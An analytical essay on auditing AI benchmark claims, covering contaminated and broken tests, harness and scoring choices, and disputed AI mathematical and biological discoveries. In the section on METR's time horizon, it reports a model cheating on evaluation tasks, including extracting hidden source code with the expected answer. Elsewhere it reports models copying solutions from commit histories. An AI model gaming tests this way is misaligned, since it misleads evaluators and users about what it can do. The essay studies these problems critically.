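Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can solve half of the rest. It scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. Another model can solve 90% of the questions on its test, but the answer key marks right answers wrong on 30% of the questions, so it scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. The scores are almost the same, but the first model's true ability is 50% and the second's is 90%. Someone has to check the questions to find out whether a company's reported score is too high or too low.

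The same question can also have both faults. If the answer key accepts only the answer the question's author had in mind, a model that works out an equally good one fails, while a model that has memorised the author's answer passes.

### A perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues asked whether language models could meet the graduation requirements for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science (*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*). They collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses and reported that GPT-4 achieved "a perfect solve rate" on a test set of 288 questions without images.

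GPT-4 marked its own answers against the stored solutions and gave full marks to 90% of its first attempts. The researchers then retried only the questions it had failed. They added three similar questions with their solutions as worked examples, then asked for step-by-step reasoning, then had GPT-4 criticise its own answers, and finally told it to answer as various named experts. The score rose with each step, to 93%, 95%, 97% and 100%.

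This procedure could only raise the score, because nobody went back to an answer that had received full marks. It also lets marking errors accumulate. If a marker wrongly passes 20% of bad answers, a model that never solves a question still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing it within five attempts.

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT undergraduates, read the paper the day it went viral and suspected problems with the data within two hours. They concluded that much of the test set let GPT-4 cheat "like a student who was fed the answers". According to Wccftech, the worked examples included solutions to the questions GPT-4 was answering, and ten questions were unsolvable. Because the leak was in the prompt rather than the training data, it was not contamination in the strict sense, but it had the same effect. The unsolvable questions should also have been a warning, because an honest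 candidate could get at most 278 of the 288 right, or 96.5%.

The students also reran GPT-4's first attempt, which used no worked examples. Of the 96 answers they had graded, about 58% were right, 32% were wrong, and the rest were either mostly right or invalid. Their grading was preliminary, and volunteers did some of it. Even if the mostly right and invalid answers all counted as right, the total would be 68%, far below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same stage. Leaked examples cannot explain that gap. GPT-4 probably marked some of its own wrong answers as right.

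The paper has since been withdrawn. The students' audit was sound and left no good evidence for a perfect score. But it did not show that GPT-4 was bad at university mathematics and computer science, since 58% on the first attempt is a respectable result.

### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders can rarely do this, and a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Some tests, such as BIG-bench, include a hidden code that developers can use to filter them out of training data, but that precaution evidently failed with GPT-4.

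Researchers can test for contamination without access to the training data by writing new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some model families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Contamination was therefore a problem for some models but a poor explanation for the leading scores.

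A fresh test only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is hard to confirm without giving both sets to people. It can also miss small effects. If a model scores about 80% on two sets of 1,000 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of three points. New questions also become less reliable with use, because they can leak into the training data of later models. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, addresses this by continually adding problems with known publication dates, so that testers can use only those published after a model was trained.

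Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions that closely resemble its training data with its scores on questions that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two programming tests. Such gaps are hard to interpret. Problems with many near-copies online are often standard exercises, which tend to be easier, so a model that had never seen the test would probably show some gap too.

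### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can also ask a model to recite the test, as in the riddle study. OpenAI tried this on SWE-bench Verified, which was for some time the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

SWE-bench (2023) gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests from the project check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on this subset.

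The audit behind this decision covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. In one case, the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

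The auditors found faults in 59.4% of the tasks they checked, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower than 59.4%, because they chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tasks are likely to be among those. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that never guesses or remembers a hidden requirement can score at most 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and part of that apparent slowdown may have come from models running out of tasks they could fairly pass.

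GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks (6.2 percentage points) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but either way it had information that the task was not supposed to supply.

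To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task to try to elicit the fix. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much of them. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

Its published examples vary in strength. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from only the task's ID, which is hard to explain without memorisation. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software should not query the database when the username is missing, which gives away half of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. Every model receives them during the test as part of the old code, so quoting them does not show that Claude knew the answer.

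Recitation tests can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a solution without being able to repeat it. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how much more likely. Its conclusion that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" is therefore stronger than its published evidence supports. The evidence does show that the last few points on this benchmark were a poor guide to which model was better.

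### A score above the ceiling

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too in July 2026, five months after recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

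An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the filter could have missed some faults.

If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

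Some of these passes have an innocent explanation, because a broken test can also be too lenient. The agents considered this the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the total), and the engineers in about 69 (9.4%). That still leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers' on tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions. A model could have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or already known the answer, or the reviewers could have been wrong to call some of these tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

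So a score above the apparent ceiling shows that something other than ordinary problem-solving may have contributed, but not how much. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound and 249 are broken. With its score of 80.3%, the model could have solved anywhere from 338 of the sound tasks (70%), if it passed every broken one, to all 482, if it passed only 105 broken ones.

OpenAI could narrow that range by publishing a score for the sound tasks alone. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so outsiders cannot calculate that score.

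### Regrading physics tests

Faults in physics benchmarks mostly made models look worse than they were. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), a preprint led by researchers at Yale University, rechecked six benchmarks on which frontier models had often scored poorly. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions.

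| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Some of the faults are easy to confirm. A PHYBench question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6), the stored answer was √6P/18, and the grading program gave no credit although the two expressions are equal. An HLE-Physics question asked for the ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, but its stored answer was −√2. A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance or speed.

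On all the benchmarks except CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers examined only questions the model had been marked wrong on. They attributed 143 of the 250 wrong marks to a faulty question or stored answer, 95 to the grader, and 12 to the model.

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports this as 250 "wrong" answers of which only 12 were genuine physics errors. That is a little too generous to the model, because reviewers blamed the benchmark whenever a question or its stored answer was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake. In 95 cases, the grader marked a right answer wrong. The other 143 involved a defective question or stored answer, and Ansari and colleagues say that the model was right in "many cases" of this kind but don't give a number.

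The reviewers, physics PhD students, also disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two of them checked. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which doesn't affect the count of model errors. The other 22 were about whether the model was at fault, and a third reviewer settled them. If all 22 had gone against the model, it would have had at most 34 errors instead of 12, still a small share of 250.

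A bigger problem with the corrected scores is how the researchers chose which questions to drop. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's original 47.3% is about 95 right answers out of 202. The researchers removed 86 faulty questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. The same 95 right answers out of the remaining 116 questions would be 82%, so dropping those questions is enough to explain the whole rise to 78.7%.

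Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the team looked for faults only in questions this model had failed. Nobody checked the 252 questions across the four benchmarks on which its answers had been marked correct. Some of those may also have wrong stored answers or lenient grading, and checking a random sample would show how much the corrected scores are inflated. The large gains on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are more convincing, because most of the model's rejected answers there were right.

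CritPt's official answers are not public, so the researchers worked out their own for 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone had repaired a question, compared with the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported for all 70. The choice of problems cannot explain the gap, because 32.3% of 70 is about 23 right answers, and even if all of them were among the 56, the model would have scored only about 40%.

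The difference must come mainly from the answers, the grading or the test conditions, and outsiders cannot tell which without the official key. Each problem had one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, so the reviewer and the model might sometimes have made the same mistake. But Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, which makes the high result more believable.

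The audit gives good reason to reject the old scores as evidence that frontier models struggle with well-defined physics problems. Its exact corrected percentages are less certain, and they don't show how well the models do research. Ansari and colleagues also had AI agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar problem in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, which can take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors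 in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set. The wiki systems-analysis.ru reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. One would expect this if a wrong answer key penalises every model that solves the problem. The old version was therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much of the mathematics they could do. Comparing an old score with a new one would also overstate progress, since part of the increase would come from the corrections.

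FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which protects them from contamination but meant that few outsiders could have noticed the errors. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, so anyone could inspect them, but developers could also train on them.

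## Changing the test conditions: tools, budgets and scoring rules

Two testers can give the same model the same sound questions and get very different scores without either making a mistake, because they may choose different test conditions. They have to decide how much computing power the model may use, which tools it gets, what information it keeps from one step to the next, how many attempts it has, and what to do if it cheats.

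Allowing several attempts can raise a model's score. For example, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. A model that succeeds on only 70% of independent attempts could get that score with four attempts at each task.

A lower score in a follow-up corrects the original claim if the test conditions are closer to those the claim stated or implied. Otherwise, the follow-up is probably testing a different claim.

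### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" solved over 25%. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer questions. Testers can increase it by letting the model reason longer, or by collecting many answers to a question and keeping the most common one.

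Within days of the public release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI reported that it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% originally claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The December version used more computing power than the public one, which OpenAI said it had tuned for speed. The testing setups may also have differed.

The problems used may also help explain the gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and the independent one. Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 problems for it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and that Epoch kept a separate set private. This arrangement was a good reason to want an independent score,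 but it is not evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Finding the cause of the gap would require running both versions of o3 on the same problems with the same budget, and outsiders had only the public version.

Epoch's figure rightly corrected the expectation that the product would score 25%, but it did not show that Chen's statement was false, because he had mentioned the unusual settings. Even 10% was five times the score he gave for earlier models. The dispute is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

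### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The organisers say that people can solve all of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

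In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old messages instead of dropping them, a method it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

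When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with both a standard harness and a provider adapter, on games that the foundation does not publish in full. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward, while the provider adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

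| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter tests how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Neither is obviously the fairer comparison with people. Human players could remember their own thoughts between moves, which is a reason to use the adapter, but ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

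Comparing a score on the adapter with one on the standard harness is plainly wrong. The most widely spread comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW corrects this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that it had printed the comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

TNW's headline overcorrects. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, so the harness could not have produced Astra's 99.9% without a better model. Some evidence against this comes from Strands Agents' developers, who report 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with their own harness, against an official 30.16%. But they were testing their own product, and an independent run on ARC Prize's unpublished games would be much more convincing.

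ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the organisers had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which they define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. That would be a reason not to call Astra AGI even if it had scored 99.9% on the standard harness.

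### Cheating and the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a metric that most readers meet as a steeply rising chart. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

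p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. A curve through those figures has k = 2/3 and would put the 95% horizon at about nine minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The nine-minute figure is indeed an extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could spoil any attempt to measure the 95% horizon directly.

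In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
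| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model tries a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%, so the choice of rule can change it considerably.

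Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had found no loophole. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust, including the 11.3 hours and the 270 hours. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

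Less dramatic choices also affect the time horizon. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Other critics think METR's test conditions hold models back. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not using Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses many programmers work with.

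### Time horizons and real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, published by the technology writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, argued that such charts badly overstate what AI can do inside companies. Naam compared them with data OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

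The OpenAI figure is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these rates, using the middle of each time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This check is rough because it uses long tasks to estimate performance on much shorter ones.

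Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are skilled but often new to the particular problem, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know the code, a ten-hour METR task could be a one-hour task at OpenAI. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's larger figures also come from extrapolating the METR chart, which METR did not do. The highest 80% horizon on the chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

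METR had warned about the rest of the gap. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes from such problems, and from the small sample of people METR timed, that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much human knowledge work. This goes too far, since progress on well-defined software tasks is surely some evidence about work that includes many of them. But Naam's data are a good reason not to read the chart as a measure of what agents can do unaided in an office.

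On the day Naam published, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

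Naam also argues that real performance is improving much more slowly than forecasters expect. His choice of an 80% success rate matters here. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The same rough curve-fitting suggests that the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes by October, which supports Naam, but that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than the four months usually quoted for METR's chart. Agents apparently improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).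 If staff started handing over harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

A METR study of Anthropic, published two weeks earlier, is compatible with Naam's short horizons, although it seems to point the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and an agent that fails half its tasks can still save time if a person quickly spots the failures. METR says its estimate could be too high because it relies on easily checked tasks. Outsiders can't easily judge the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

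## Checking whether a discovery is new: mathematics and science

When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, there is no answer key to check the result against, as there is for most benchmarks. Other researchers have to determine whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the model did. A model that copies a correct proof from a forgotten paper has not discovered anything new. Even when a result is correct and new, people may have done much of the work by choosing the problem, suggesting a method or discarding failed attempts.

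### The problems GPT-5 looked up

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems of widely varying difficulty. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website that lists each one as open or solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A problem could therefore be listed as open simply because Bloom had not heard of a solution.

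On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". The model had found a 20-year-old solution to Erdős problem 339. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten more problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

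Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

The correction was sound, though Bubeck's original post did not need correcting. But some commentators drew much larger conclusions. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that the model had regurgitated answers "as its own". By Bubeck's account, GPT-5 had identified problem 339 as already solved, and Weil, not the model, presented old answers as new. His mistake also gave almost no evidence about what later models would be able to prove.

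### Solutions to problems that were open

AI systems soon solved several Erdős problems that really were open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* cautions that these early results were hard to interpret, because nobody knew how much the problems mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them. An OpenAI model produced a more important result when it resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described such results as significant autonomous contributions to mathematics.

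These successes did not show how often AI fails, so Epoch asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. His selection became a benchmark of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof of the formal statement is correct, but people still have to check that the statement matches the original problem.

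Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
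| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the 3% score partly reflects the budget. It may also reflect the requirement to use Lean. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A model could find a proof and still score zero because it used up its budget translating the proof into Lean. Epoch spent over $220,000 in all, but most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

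By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI had published that month. Bloom had fixed the list in August, so OpenAI could not have chosen the problems on it to suit its model. Within a year of Weil's mistake, language models were doing more than looking up answers.

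### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, and that another model then took 17 hours to put it into Lean.

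Stan (2026) published a sceptical account, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The headline was soon out of date, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a paper and the Lean proof. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR they believed the proof was technically correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the proof at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI said it would not claim the money.

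Credit is harder to settle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working in the same area. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that the pair had solved a related problem. Their result was about the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity under an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result came first. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

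Lean cannot resolve this dispute, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. Investigators would need records of what the agents and their supervisors had seen. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour helped by suggesting that a famous problem might be within reach. But such a rumour provides very little of the content of a 166-page proof, so unless the allegations are true, the system did most of the mathematical work.

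Mathematicians have also complained that the proof teaches them little. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it was "not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. This is a fair criticism of the paper's value to mathematicians, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the model solved the problem.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem and all the results are correct, the success rate was about 9%.

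About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

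Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but experts could not have read hundreds of papers so quickly, so this figure is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make it much easier to judge what the model can do.

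Other mathematicians disagree about the release as a whole. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it began a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific that the model had probably generated them itself, which makes it harder to know whether anyone had tried to answer them before.

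In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results. The model replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence of an error, since a model may reject a correct proof that it cannot follow.

### An enzyme system and an unpublished thesis

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool.

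Anthropic's researchers told Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and selected 20 candidates. One agent noticed repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

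The pattern appears to be real, but nobody knows what it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic said that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein.

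Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding" and that he had shared drafts of his thesis and analyses of these systems with Claude through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives a similar account, in which his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

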